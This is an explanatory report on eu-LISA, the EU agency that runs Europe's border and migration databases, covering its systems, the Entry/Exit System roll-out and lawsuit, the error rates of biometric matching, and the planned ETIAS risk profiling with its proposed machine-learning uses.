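# eu-LISA, the EU agency in Tallinn that runs Europe's border databases, and its use of AI

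## The agency and the databases it runs

eu-LISA is the European Union agency that builds and operates the shared databases behind border checks, visas, asylum and police alerts. Its long official name gives its task as the "operational management of large-scale IT systems" in what EU law calls the area of freedom, security and justice. It works mainly for the national authorities of the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that have abolished checks at their shared borders and apply common rules at their external ones. When a border guard at Lisbon airport scans a visa, or a consular officer in Manila opens an application, much of what appears on the screen comes from systems that eu-LISA runs. Questions about AI arise in two parts of that work, the comparison of faces and fingerprints and the planned screening of travellers for risk, and both depend on what the databases hold.

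### From operator to builder

Once a person could drive from Portugal to Germany without showing a passport, police and border guards wanted a shared list of people to arrest, people to turn away and cars to seize. The Schengen Information System (SIS), a database of alerts on people and objects, opened in 1995 to provide one. Eurodac, the EU database of biometric data on asylum applicants and people found crossing a border or staying irregularly, followed in 2003. The Visa Information System (VIS), which holds Schengen visa applications and decisions, opened in 2011.

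By the late 2000s, these databases had grown enough to need a dedicated authority to manage them, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A regulation of October 2011 created eu-LISA, which began work on 1 December 2012 and took over VIS that month. It took over SIS in May 2013 and Eurodac in June 2013, according to its *Single Programming Document 2026–2028* (2025).

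The agency's first mandate was mostly to keep existing systems running. The migration crisis of 2015 and 2016 and a heightened threat of terrorism followed, along with worries about identity fraud and about data scattered across unconnected systems. In 2018, a new regulation required the agency to develop two large new systems and to connect the databases with each other. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records short-stay visitors' entries, exits and refusals of entry, replacing passport stamps. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is a planned pre-travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa.

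Lawmakers have kept giving the agency more systems to build since then. It now also has to deliver an index of criminal convictions of non-EU nationals, a platform for joint police investigations, a router for police data and another for airline passenger data. The agency is much better at running old systems than at building new ones.

### Sites, money and responsibilities

eu-LISA has its seat and administrative headquarters in Tallinn, but it develops and runs its systems in Strasbourg. A backup site in Sankt Johann im Pongau, a small town in the Austrian Alps, can take over if Strasbourg fails. A liaison office in Brussels deals with the EU institutions. The law requires the agency to manage one system, e-CODEX, exclusively from Tallinn. e-CODEX is a channel for exchanging court documents across borders.

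Tillmann Keber has led the agency as executive director since 1 October 2025. He answers to a management board of national and Commission representatives. The agency had 417 staff at the end of 2025, according to the EU's official profile. eu-LISA's *Final Annual Accounts FY 2025* show revenue of €357.6 million, nearly all of it from the EU budget. Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in Schengen but not in the EU, contributed €18.7 million of that revenue. Expenses came to €391.2 million, including €47.0 million for staff and about €49 million of depreciation on software, buildings and equipment.

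eu-LISA runs the central systems, but national authorities enter the data, search it and decide who gets a visa, who receives asylum and whom the police arrest. The Commission proposes the laws that set what each database may hold and who may access it, the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them, and the Commission then fills in the technical rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the agency handles personal data.

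A country that enters a false alert about someone is responsible for correcting it, while eu-LISA is responsible for fixing the central system if it goes down. The countries and the agency share responsibility for data quality. In 2025, for example, the central Eurodac system rejected 27,481 sets of fingerprints as too poor to use, about 3% of the total, and the countries that had sent them had to try again.

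### Two ways to look someone up

Most searches in these databases use text, such as a name, document number or number plate. The agency calls these alphanumeric searches. The alternative is to search with an image of a fingerprint or face. Software converts the image into a biometric template, a numerical representation that it can compare with other templates.

The two kinds of comparison are verification and identification. Verification (one-to-one) tests whether a person is who they say they are, for instance by comparing a traveller's fingerprints with those in the file for the visa they present. Identification (one-to-many) looks for a person among all stored records, with no name to start from. Identification is harder because the software has to tell one person apart from millions of others.

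### SIS: alerts on people and things

At the end of 2025 SIS held 94.6 million alerts, according to eu-LISA's *2025 SIS Annual Statistics* (2026). All but 2 million concerned objects, mostly passports, identity cards and other issued documents, along with vehicles and number plates.

The 2 million alerts on people are the sensitive part, and their number has doubled since 2022. Only a small share concern wanted criminals, though SIS is known as a list of them. Three quarters fall under immigration law. About 41% concern non-EU nationals whom a country has ordered to leave, and another 34% concern non-EU nationals whom border guards should refuse entry. A further 11% concern people whom the police want checked, often discreetly, or whom a country has flagged for national security. The rest include alerts on missing people, witnesses and suspects sought for arrest.

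All 27 EU countries search SIS, as do four associated countries, the EU police agency Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. Together they ran 17.8 billion searches in 2025, 18% more than the year before. At least 12 billion of these came from automatic processes, such as reading number plates by camera and checking airline passenger lists in bulk. The Netherlands and Belgium accounted for just over half the total. Only about 13 million were fingerprint searches, but that was 88% more than the year before.

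Each alert carries an instruction to arrest a person, refuse entry, seize a car, or note where the car was and let it go. An officer who gets a match, or hit, follows the instruction. The country's SIRENE bureau, a central office that each participating state maintains, then exchanges further details with the country that issued the alert. The bureaux reported 364,984 hits on other countries' alerts in 2025, 8% fewer than in 2024. That is roughly one for every 49,000 searches. A camera that checks every passing car will mostly check cars with no alert, which helps explain the low ratio. The count also leaves out hits on a country's own alerts.

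The largest category, the 819,413 alerts on people under an order to leave, produced 103,901 hits abroad. Member states confirmed 20,392 departures after such hits at an external border.

### VIS: visa applicants

VIS covers people who apply for a short-stay visa. The consulate creates a file with the application, the applicant's fingerprints and a facial image, and later adds the decision. At the end of 2025 the database held 49.7 million applications, 45.7 million fingerprint sets and 49.6 million facial images, according to eu-LISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Consulates added 12 million of those applications that year.

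Authorities use matches in VIS for different purposes. A consulate that finds a match can see the applicant's earlier applications, including any that another country refused. At the border, a match between a traveller's fingerprints and the visa file suggests that the visa belongs to the traveller, and a mismatch gives the guard reason to check further. An asylum authority may find that another country once issued the person a visa, which can make that country responsible for the asylum claim. Police forces and Europol can also search VIS in cases of terrorism and serious crime.

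Authorities used both kinds of biometric comparison in 2025, running 7.5 million "authentications" (the agency's word for verification) and 8 million biometric searches. They also ran 29 million text searches. A reform the EU adopted in 2021 will extend VIS to long-stay visas and residence permits, so it will cover people who live in Europe as well as visitors. The agency has delayed the first phase to 2028 and the second to 2029.

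### Eurodac: asylum applicants and irregular migrants

EU law makes one country responsible for each asylum claim, and Eurodac exists to help work out which one. Until June 2026 it relied almost entirely on fingerprints. Under the old rules, described in eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, countries took fingerprints from everyone aged 14 or over who applied for asylum, and the system kept them for ten years. It kept fingerprints for 18 months if they came from people caught crossing an external border irregularly. Authorities could also check the fingerprints of someone they found staying irregularly, but Eurodac did not store those. Besides fingerprints, the records listed sex, place and date of application, a reference number and a few other dates, but no names.

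Every new application triggered an automatic search of the whole database. A match with an earlier asylum application showed that the person had already applied somewhere, and a match with a border-crossing record showed where they had entered. Either could lead one country to ask another to take the case.

In 2025 countries sent Eurodac 1,142,263 sets of fingerprints, 18% fewer than in 2024, and 686,054 of these came with asylum applications. The searches produced 210,471 matches with an asylum application in another country, though someone who has applied in three countries can be counted more than once. At the end of the year the database held 7.1 million sets, nearly all from asylum applicants. Police forces and Europol may also search it, under strict conditions and as a last resort. They sent 1,103 searches during the year, fewer than one in a thousand transmissions.

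The new Eurodac began operating on 12 June 2026 as part of the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of laws from 2024. Its regulation lowers the minimum age from 14 to six and adds facial images, names, dates of birth, nationalities and identity documents to the fingerprints already stored. Eurodac now also stores the data of people found staying irregularly, and it keeps records of irregular border crossings for five years instead of 18 months. eu-LISA fairly describes the result as a "fully-fledged asylum and migration database". The old system had the narrow purpose of showing who had applied for asylum where, but authorities can now search the database for people, including young children, by face or by name. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to its future size because it now records whole groups of people it previously left out.

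### Interoperability

For most of their history these databases worked separately. A man could appear in VIS under one name and in SIS under another, and nobody would notice unless an officer thought to check both. Eurodac, having no names at all, was even harder to connect with the rest. Two regulations of 2019 set out to fix this under the heading of interoperability, which in practice means five pieces of shared software:

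- The European Search Portal sends one query to all the systems that the officer has a right to search.
- The Shared Biometric Matching Service (sBMS) stores templates and compares fingerprints and faces for several databases.
- The Common Identity Repository gathers the names, document details and biometric data of non-EU nationals in one place.
- The Multiple-Identity Detector looks for the same person under different identities, or different people under the same one.
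- The Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS) holds anonymised data from the systems for statistics and risk analysis.

Only sBMS, which started in May 2025, was in operation by the end of that year. The timetable for the rest has slipped repeatedly. As of mid-2026 the agency planned to connect SIS to the shared components in 2027 and VIS in 2028, nearly a decade after the EU passed the laws.

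### The Entry/Exit System contract

eu-LISA's 417 staff can't write and maintain all this by themselves, so the agency also hires contractors. Its *Annual List of Contracts Signed in 2025* includes a €65.5 million contract for monitoring and maintaining platforms and infrastructure, which went to a consortium led by the Belgian arm of the IT company NTT Data. The contract may run for more than a year, but it is worth well over what the agency spends annually on all its staff.

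The EES shows how this can go wrong. In 2019 the agency hired IBM's Belgian subsidiary, the French IT group Atos and the Italian defence company Leonardo to build the core of the system under a €142 million contract. *EU sues IBM, Atos and Leonardo over border system delays* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the contract's value had risen by about half, to €212 million, by 2021. The EES was due to open in 2022, but it started on 12 October 2025 and reached full operation only in April 2026.

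On 22 December 2025 eu-LISA went to court over what its accounts call "various delays in the delivery of the EES by a contracting consortium". In the accounts, the agency gives no sum and says it is too early to judge the likely outcome. The case is before Harju County Court, Estonia's largest district court, which had neither held nor scheduled a hearing by 9 November 2026.

The companies' side is known only through letters that the *Financial Times* saw. In October 2021 the Belgian arms of Atos and IBM contested a fine, citing outside causes, including Covid-19. In February 2022 they and Leonardo objected to the agency's new deadlines and how it was running the project. *EU sues over delays to border control biometrics* (Kobie, 2026) quotes their accusation that eu-LISA was "ignoring reality".

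The pandemic can explain problems in 2020 and 2021, but it is a much weaker excuse for a system that opened in late 2025. The complaint about management is harder to dismiss, because the European Commission came to a similar view. In its evaluation, the Commission attributed delays in the EES and other new systems partly to how the agency managed contractors, coordinated its departments and allocated resources. This suggests that the agency's own conduct will come up in court, though it does not settle who breached the contract.

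Meanwhile, the two sides have had to keep working together. The contract expired in 2025 and other companies have taken over the work, but the agency says the original three stayed responsible for the project until August 2026. In the year it filed its claim, eu-LISA signed another €15.4 million of orders under the same EES contract. Leonardo also led the consortium that supplied the agency with IT security services.

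### The Commission's evaluation

The evaluation, dated 26 January 2026, is broadly positive. It calls the agency "indispensable" and argues that member states could not have achieved the same results alone, because without a central body Europe's systems would be far more fragmented.

Users praised the agency's operations, telling the evaluators that it keeps existing systems running and reacts quickly when something breaks. Its own figures support this. In 2025 SIS was available 99.92% of the time, Eurodac 99.97% and VIS 99.78%. VIS, the lowest of the three, was offline for about 19 hours over the year, which the agency attributes to maintenance.

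The Commission is much less positive about the agency's record in building new systems. The EES, ETIAS, the conviction index and the reform of VIS all ran significantly late. Some of the causes are organisational: rigid units, oversized teams, overlapping responsibilities, and work spread over three sites. Governance meetings also take up a lot of time. The Commission's main criticism is of an "excessive reliance on external contractors", which leaves the agency without enough in-house knowledge to supervise them.

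This evaluation is a good source on whether the agency delivers what governments ordered, but it offers little on how the systems affect the people whose data they hold. The Commission proposes the laws that the agency carries out and sits on the agency's board. It consulted eu-LISA's staff and contractors, national authorities, other EU bodies and data protection authorities, but its list of participants includes no travellers, asylum applicants or rights groups.

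The evaluation produced 54 recommendations and gave priority to 11, including a staffing strategy, a technology strategy, less dependence on contractors and stronger in-house legal services. The Commission decided against reopening the agency's mandate for now, even though some improvements, such as wider use of cloud computing, would require it. It reasoned that introducing a new legal basis while so many projects were late would probably delay them further.

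The agency has drafted an action plan in response and begun to write more software itself, with the new Eurodac as the pilot. Its own developers worked in short cycles and released the central system in stages, and Eurodac opened on the date set by law. The delivery was not complete, since the management board had committed only to "key functionalities" for that date, but starting on time was a real improvement over the EES.

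## The Entry/Exit System and the matching of faces and fingerprints

Most foreign visitors now encounter eu-LISA's matching software through the EES, which opened about three years late. The system covers short-stay visitors from outside the EU and the associated countries, with or without a visa. They provide a facial photograph and usually fingerprints, which the software compares with those already in the database.

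### A first visit and a second

Suppose a Canadian tourist lands in Lisbon on 10 January 2027, on her first trip to Europe since the system opened. Canadians don't need a visa for a short stay, so she has no file in VIS. The officer scans her passport, searches the EES for her details and finds nothing. She then gives a facial image and four fingerprints, which first-time travellers must provide, according to Travel Extra's *E-Day* (2026).

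The software then runs an identification search, comparing the traveller's biometrics with those of everyone in the EES in case she has come before under another name, perhaps after a refusal. If it finds no match, the officer creates a file in the central system with her passport details, face, fingerprints, and date and place of entry. The officer can still ask why she has come and how she will pay for her stay.

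When she returns on 1 April, her passport details bring up her file, and the software only has to verify that she is the same person. The officer sees the result alongside her earlier entries and exits, any refusals, and the number of days she may still stay. If the images don't match, the officer can run a full identification search. The officer decides whether to admit her, so a failed match doesn't bar her automatically.

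The EES takes no fingerprints from children under 12 or from people who physically can't give them. It recorded 978,940 such exemptions in the first quarter of 2026, according to eu-LISA's quarterly statistics (2026). For these travellers, the software can match only the face. Visa holders don't give fingerprints again, because VIS already has them.

### Counting to 90

A short-stay visitor may spend at most 90 days in the Schengen area in any 180-day period. To check a given day, the system counts back 180 days, including that day, and adds up the days the person spent in the area. The days of arrival and departure both count.

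Suppose the Canadian tourist left on 28 February, after 50 days. When she comes back on 1 April, all 50 still fall within the window, so she has 40 left and must leave by 10 May. She then can't return until 9 July, when 10 January drops out of the window and frees one day. Each day after that frees another, until her whole winter trip has dropped out.

A computer can easily calculate how long a traveller has stayed if every entry and exit is recorded. If an exit is missing, a traveller who went home appears to have stayed. EU law therefore required authorities to disregard the automatic calculator during the roll-out, when many crossing points weren't yet using the system, and eu-LISA published no overstay figures for that period.

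### Inside the matching engine

The comparisons run on sBMS, the shared matching engine. It started on 19 May 2025, nearly five months before the EES, on the date set in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875*. By law it stores templates made from the biometric data in SIS and the Common Identity Repository. Its size is 400 million templates, according to Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control*, but this is probably the planned capacity, since the EES held no travellers' data yet.

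eu-LISA (2021) described the matching process in an internal roadmap for its AI projects. A convolutional neural network, a type of AI widely used to analyse images, turns each picture of a face or fingerprint into a template. For faces, this technique has replaced older methods of image analysis. For fingerprints, it supplements them, and it is especially useful for poor or partial prints. The software then compares two templates and computes a score that expresses how likely they are to come from the same person. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match.

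By this account, AI builds the templates but plays no part in the one-to-one comparison. The agency made no similar statement about one-to-many searches. It was writing almost four years before sBMS opened, so the software may have changed since. If the neural network makes a poor template from a blurred photograph, the comparison will be less accurate, whether or not the comparison itself uses AI.

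### How a small error rate produces many errors

Specialists use several rates to describe how a matching system fails:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as a match.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the software wrongly rejects.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return somebody anyway.

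Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern:

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 comparisons of different people | False non-matches per 100,000 comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 300 |
| 70 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 10 | 3,000 |

Someone using another person's passport has the best chance of getting through at a match threshold of 60. At 80, they will almost certainly fail, but so will 3% of honest travellers, who will then need a second check. These checks lengthen queues at busy airports.

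A threshold that works for verification can be useless for identification. At a threshold of 80, the false match rate in the table is one in 10,000. At that rate, a search through 50 million records would return about 5,000 strangers. With N records and a false match rate of FMR, the false positive identification rate is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small. To return a stranger in one search out of 1,000, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 50 billion. The formula is a simplification because it treats all comparisons as independent, although some people resemble each other more than others do. Still, it shows why identification needs a much stricter threshold and why combining several fingerprints helps.

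Even a good identification system makes many mistakes if enough people pass through it. Suppose border guards run 300,000 identification searches a day, and 30 of those travellers are in the database under another name (both numbers are invented). With a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, the searches produce about 300 wrong matches a day, or nearly 110,000 a year. Even if the software also catches all 30, ten out of eleven travellers it flags will be innocent. A stricter threshold might cut the wrong matches to 30 a day, but the software would then miss some of the travellers who are in the database under another name.

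An officer who understands these odds will treat a match as a reason to look more closely, rather than accept it unchecked and risk accusing an innocent traveller of using a false identity.

The Commission set performance requirements for sBMS in two decisions of August 2021. An earlier decision, Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329, covers the quality of the images in the EES and how authorities must monitor accuracy.

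### Testing on real travellers

The Commission could open sBMS only after eu-LISA had declared a comprehensive test with national authorities successful. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a March 2026 policy brief by eu-LISA, the Commission, Europol and Frontex, gives more detail about another evaluation. Before the EES opened, eu-LISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a one-time test of sBMS on nearly 500,000 real records from VIS.

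The EDPS approved this use of visa applicants' data, and it had already recommended using real data in an August 2022 opinion on sBMS. According to eu-LISA's summary, the opinion said that agencies should generally avoid testing on live personal data without a clear legal basis. But it recommended a representative sample of real records because the EDPS thought that synthetic data would give too little assurance against bias and that vendors' own accuracy figures weren't enough.

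The recommendation to use more personal data is unusual for a data protection authority, but the reasoning is sound. If software works less well for older women than for young men, a test will reveal this only if it includes realistic images of both. The drawback is that people who gave their fingerprints to get a visa also become test subjects.

The VIS sample did not fully represent EES travellers. In the brief, eu-LISA argues that test data should resemble operational data in image quality, demographics, equipment and surroundings. VIS holds biometrics that people gave when they applied for visas. The EES also covers travellers who don't need visas, such as Americans, Britons and Brazilians, and it collects their images at busy border posts. A one-time test also can't show how accuracy changes as the database grows or the software changes.

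eu-LISA gives the error rates from this test neither in the brief nor in its EES statistics. It should have figures from daily use as well. According to the 2021 roadmap, officers can report whether a result was right, and the agency uses this feedback to calculate the observed accuracy and compare it with the values in the contract. Without such figures, nobody outside can tell whether the real system is closer to 300 wrong matches a day or to 30.

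The brief is about a wider version of this problem. European authorities rely mainly on evaluations by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that has tested biometric software since the 1990s. NIST compares many vendors' products on the same data and publishes the results, including differences between demographic groups. eu-LISA and its co-authors consider this work the state of the art, but they worry that NIST designs its tests around the needs of US agencies such as the FBI and might stop sharing results outside the United States. A few European institutes, notably a German centre that has operated since 2021, do similar work on a much smaller scale and mostly don't publish it.

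The paper proposes building a European alternative in two steps. The first is a shared repository of biometric data that reflects the people and situations European authorities deal with. The second is a secure platform where vendors could submit their software for automatic testing. Trials of complete systems, including cameras and scanners, would follow.

The paper considers collecting data from national authorities or from travellers who consent, but concludes that the data eu-LISA already holds is the most practical source. It treats the legal basis for testing on real data as clear for sBMS in the context of the EES, but not for VIS or SIS, let alone for testing products that other authorities might buy. It suggests that a Commission proposal of November 2025 to amend data protection law could help.

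The case for public, comparable tests is strong, and eu-LISA deserves credit for admitting how few Europe has of its own. But the proposal isn't fully independent. The paper distinguishes between tests by a vendor, by the organisation that uses a system, and by an outside party, and favours the last. eu-LISA runs the systems in question, so if it also supplied the data and hosted the platform, an outside body would still have to set the tests and publish all the results.

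### The first year

Countries had 180 days from the start on 12 October 2025 to phase in the EES, and they could leave out biometrics for the first 60 days. eu-LISA announced the end of the roll-out on 10 April 2026 in *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU*. By then the system had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, according to a Commission statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*.

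Six months later the total had reached nearly 230 million entries and exits at about 1,500 crossing points, with about 80,000 refusals. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for home affairs and migration, gave these figures in an interview with *Politico*, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, havalimanlarında uygulanan Giriş/Çıkış Sistemi'ndeki aksaklıklardan üye ülkeleri sorumlu tuttu*. He said 2,000 of those refused were security threats, for example because of links to terrorism or organised crime.

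The Commission says that registering a traveller takes 70 seconds on average when the system is "functioning at full capacity". At that rate, registering a plane with 180 first-time visitors would take three and a half hours at one booth, or 35 minutes at six, and planes often land close together. The average also excludes time spent queuing.

Airports were struggling even before the roll-out ended. Belgium postponed biometric registration at Brussels Airport in spring 2026, after France and the Netherlands had also put it off, according to EMN Belgium's *Belgium postpones biometric registration for third-country nationals at Brussels Airport* (2026). The airport's chief executive later warned of "absolute chaos" in the summer, and some passengers reportedly waited several hours, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport warns of 'absolute chaos' over border control queues this summer*.

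By August, authorities were switching the system off when too many people arrived at once, so they collected no biometrics from those travellers, as Macdonald reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (2026). A formal grace period for countries that weren't ready expired on 6 September, according to Corry in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (2026). The Commission had insisted it wouldn't extend the deadline. It then informally let nine countries delay full biometric checks indefinitely, as Liang found in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026).

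*Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that airlines and airports called for six changes in October, including more registration before travellers reach the border. Brunner blamed the member states, which had agreed to the system and, in his view, had enough time to prepare. National authorities do staff the booths, but nine countries need more time after a six-month roll-out and a five-month grace period, so the timetable was probably also too optimistic.

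The switch-offs also leave gaps in the record of who has crossed the border. If officers let a traveller through without recording his face or fingerprints, a later search can't identify him under another name. "Fully deployed" therefore means only that every country has the system in place.

### What refusals can and cannot measure

Brunner has pointed to the number of refusals as proof that the EES works. In September he attributed all of them, then about 70,000, to wrong and false documents, as quoted in Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). eu-LISA's figures for the first quarter of 2026 tell a different story:

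| Ground for refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 |
| Already stayed 90 days in 180 | 4,353 |
| Alert in SIS or a national register | 3,047 |
| No valid visa, residence permit or travel document | 3,292 |
| Insufficient money for the stay | 1,401 |
| Considered a public threat | 473 |
| False travel document, visa or residence permit | 200 |
| Refused to give biometric data | 17 |

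False documents account for 1% of these 19,985 refusals, and document problems of all kinds for about 17%. The pattern continued into the summer. Of the 43,728 refusals since the launch, 16,383 involved travellers who couldn't sufficiently justify their trip, according to The Connexion's *EES* (2026).

Guards could already refuse people on most of these grounds when they stamped passports. The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026) reports that nearly 7,000 travellers had been refused for using up their 90 days by 20 April 2026. Almost all of those refusals date from the months when authorities had to disregard the automatic calculator, so guards presumably relied on stamps and other evidence. Without a comparable count from before the EES, the totals can't show how many people the EES caught that the old system would have missed.

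The totals also depend on who arrives and where the system is running. In the last months of 2025, Poland recorded 2,760 refusals and Spain four, according to eu-LISA's annual statistics (2026). More than half of Poland's refusals involved travellers who had used up their 90 days. The difference between the two countries is not evidence that fingerprint matching works better in Poland.

The refusal statistics don't show matching errors either. A failed match is not on the list of grounds for refusal, and the 17 people in the last row declined to give biometrics. If the software wrongly rejects an honest traveller, she will probably face a delay and a second check, which the refusal statistics don't count. If it confuses her with someone who has overstayed, and the officer doesn't notice, she will appear in the table as an overstayer. To measure accuracy, eu-LISA would have to count how often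 officers found that a match, or a failure to match, was wrong.

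## Risk screening of travellers and the agency's plans for AI

The EES records what visitors do at the border, while ETIAS is meant to assess visa-free visitors before they set off. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the law behind ETIAS, lists three risks: threats to security, illegal immigration and the spread of disease. Software will automatically approve applicants it does not flag. Officials will examine the others, including some flagged only because they resemble a group with a poor record.

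### From application to decision

Travellers fill in an online form and pay €20. They give their identity and passport details, home address, education, occupation and first destination, and declare any criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. They do not give fingerprints.

The central system then compares the application with EU databases, Europol's data and two Interpol databases of travel documents. It might find that the passport is stolen, for example, or that SIS holds an alert to refuse the person entry. It also searches a watchlist, to which Europol and national authorities add people they suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or expect to commit it. Finally, the screening rules algorithm compares the application with risk indicators.

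Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm Assisted Decision Making*, distinguish between automated data matching and profiling. The database and watchlist checks are matching, because they look for information about the applicant. The screening rules compare the applicant with a type of traveller, which makes them profiling, and they can flag someone with a clean record who passes every other check.

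If there is no hit, the system normally issues the permit within minutes, according to the European Parliament's *European travel information and authorisation system (ETIAS)*. The permit lasts three years or until the passport expires. A hit goes to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, which has 12 hours to check whether the data really match. If they do, or if doubts remain, a national unit decides, normally within 96 hours of the application, or later if it needs more information.

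The system can therefore approve an application by itself, but only a person can refuse one. The law also forbids national officers from deciding automatically on the basis of a screening hit. They must assess each applicant individually.

### How statistics become risk indicators

Article 33, in the chapter *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". Officials produce the indicators in four steps:

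1. They collect evidence. The EES and ETIAS supply statistics on groups with unusual rates of overstaying, refused entry or refused permits, and on links between applicants' answers and overstaying. National authorities add evidence of their own about overstays, refusals and security threats, and health bodies report outbreaks.
2. The Commission defines the risks in general terms. The European Commission expects the evidence to yield sets of characteristics of groups associated with each risk.
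3. The Commission lists the specific risks in a further legal act, and must review them at least every six months.
4. Frontex turns each specific risk into one or more indicators, which may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and job group.

An indicator may never be based solely on age or sex. It also may not use information that reveals a person's colour, race, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, opinions, religion, trade union membership, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability or sexual orientation.

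These lists conflict in practice because a permitted trait can reveal a forbidden one. In *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing and border policy, reports that an advisory board on fundamental rights uses Detroit as an example. About 80% of the city's residents are Black, so an indicator that includes Detroit could disadvantage Black applicants even if no file records anyone's race. Statewatch reports that the board therefore treats nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited indicators, but Article 33 expressly permits both. Frontex will have to test whether a particular combination of traits works as a substitute for race.

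The statistics can also mislead. Missing exit records in the EES inflate overstay rates, and refusals reflect officers' choices as well as travellers' behaviour. Once an indicator flags a group, officers will examine its members more closely and probably refuse more of them. Those refusals can then be used as evidence that the group is risky. Frontex must evaluate its indicators after use, which could reveal this loop, but only if it compares flagged applicants with similar applicants who were not flagged.

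### A waiter from Auckland

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of visa-free visitors overstay, but the EES shows a rate of 5% among people aged 18 to 25 who live in Auckland and work in hospitality. The Commission could then list overstaying by young seasonal workers as a specific risk, and Frontex could write an indicator that combines the age range, the city and the job group.

A 23-year-old waiter from Auckland applies to spend two months in Spain. He has never been to Europe, a search of the databases finds nothing about him, and he isn't on the watchlist. But he fits all three parts of the indicator. Frontex staff confirm that his answers match it, and the file goes to the national unit in Spain, his first destination. An officer there can ask for documents, such as a letter from his employer, before deciding. If she refuses the application, he can appeal in Spain.

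If he were 26, or a teacher, he would have his permit within minutes. The group's overstay rate is five times the average, but 950 of every 1,000 applicants who fit the indicator would still go home on time. The EDPS (2021) wanted Frontex to define indicators that flag as few innocent people as possible. As with the threshold for matching faces, there is a trade-off, because a narrower indicator would flag fewer innocent people but miss more people who go on to overstay.

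The outcome depends heavily on the officer's review. If she looks for evidence about the waiter himself, the flag means a few days' delay and some paperwork. But she may treat the flag itself as evidence, in which case she penalises him for what other young people from his city did.

### Who is responsible, and when it starts

eu-LISA develops ETIAS and manages it technically, but it doesn't choose whom to flag. Frontex writes the indicators, verifies hits around the clock and audits how the system affects fundamental rights. National units decide the flagged cases and handle any later withdrawal of a permit.

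Two boards advise on the indicators. The Screening Board represents the national units, Frontex and Europol, and Frontex must consult it before adopting or changing an indicator. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board has five members: Frontex's fundamental rights officer and one representative each from Frontex's consultative forum, the EDPS, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. This board can read Frontex's audits and must publish an annual report, but it can only make recommendations.

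ETIAS has no launch date. The EU had planned to open it in late 2026 but then moved the start to 2027, Klurman (2026) reported in July in *EU delays ETIAS ‘visa’ system, again*. By August, the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely because of technical failures in the EES, according to Corry (2026) in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*. eu-LISA's board was due to discuss a new plan in September. In mid-October there was still no date, and the travel trade and Frontex had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers, Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*.

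ETIAS depends on the EES partly because the law requires eu-LISA to reuse EES hardware and software for it where possible. The ETIAS screening rules also depend on EES statistics.

Legal problems could delay ETIAS further. In a March 2026 report, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection impact assessment wouldn't be ready. According to Statewatch, Frontex blamed persistent legal uncertainty, because the Commission hadn't issued guidance due in 2024. A Belgian rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, has also brought a case over Belgium's use of ETIAS. The EU Court of Justice must decide whether Belgium's broad definition of a security risk, which includes threats to a country's international relations, respects the rule that authorities may process data only for specified purposes.

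### Machine learning in the statistics store

eu-LISA has considered using machine learning to look for risky groups of travellers, though officials could also do this with ordinary tables and a calculator. The machine learning would be used within CRRS, the store of anonymised data from VIS, ETIAS, the EES and other systems. Anonymisation protects the people whose data go into the statistics, but not later applicants who fit a risk pattern found in those data.

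In its October 2021 roadmap, eu-LISA planned to use AI in CRRS to help manage the ETIAS screening rules and risk profiles, and later to support the reformed VIS. The technical specifications included a "data lake", a large store of data in varied formats, with machine learning and a way to query it in everyday language. The Commission called this component "necessary despite not being explicitly addressed in the applicable legal texts", arguing that the risk analysis in ETIAS requires such a tool. That is debatable, because the law requires statistics and correlations, which analysts can produce without machine learning.

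A consortium of the IT company Unisys and the consultancy Wavestone then studied the idea. eu-LISA's *AI in CRRS in the Context of ETIAS and Revised VIS* (2022) sets out seven possible uses:

- finding groups of travellers with shared characteristics that point to a risk
- checking proposed risk profiles against past data and marking unusual cases as suspicious
- looking for correlations between profiles
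- extracting patterns from text
- detecting when an indicator no longer fits the data
- answering questions through a chatbot
- helping staff verify a hit

The consultants estimated that all seven would take about 2,050 working days, or roughly a year's work for nine people. They thought some open-source tools were mature enough to use safely.

The study also lists "unbiased decisions" among the benefits of AI, which is far too optimistic, because a model that learns from past refusals will learn any prejudice in them. The consultants were inconsistent about prediction. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* points out that they ruled out forecasting the future but proposed a component to "produce predictions".

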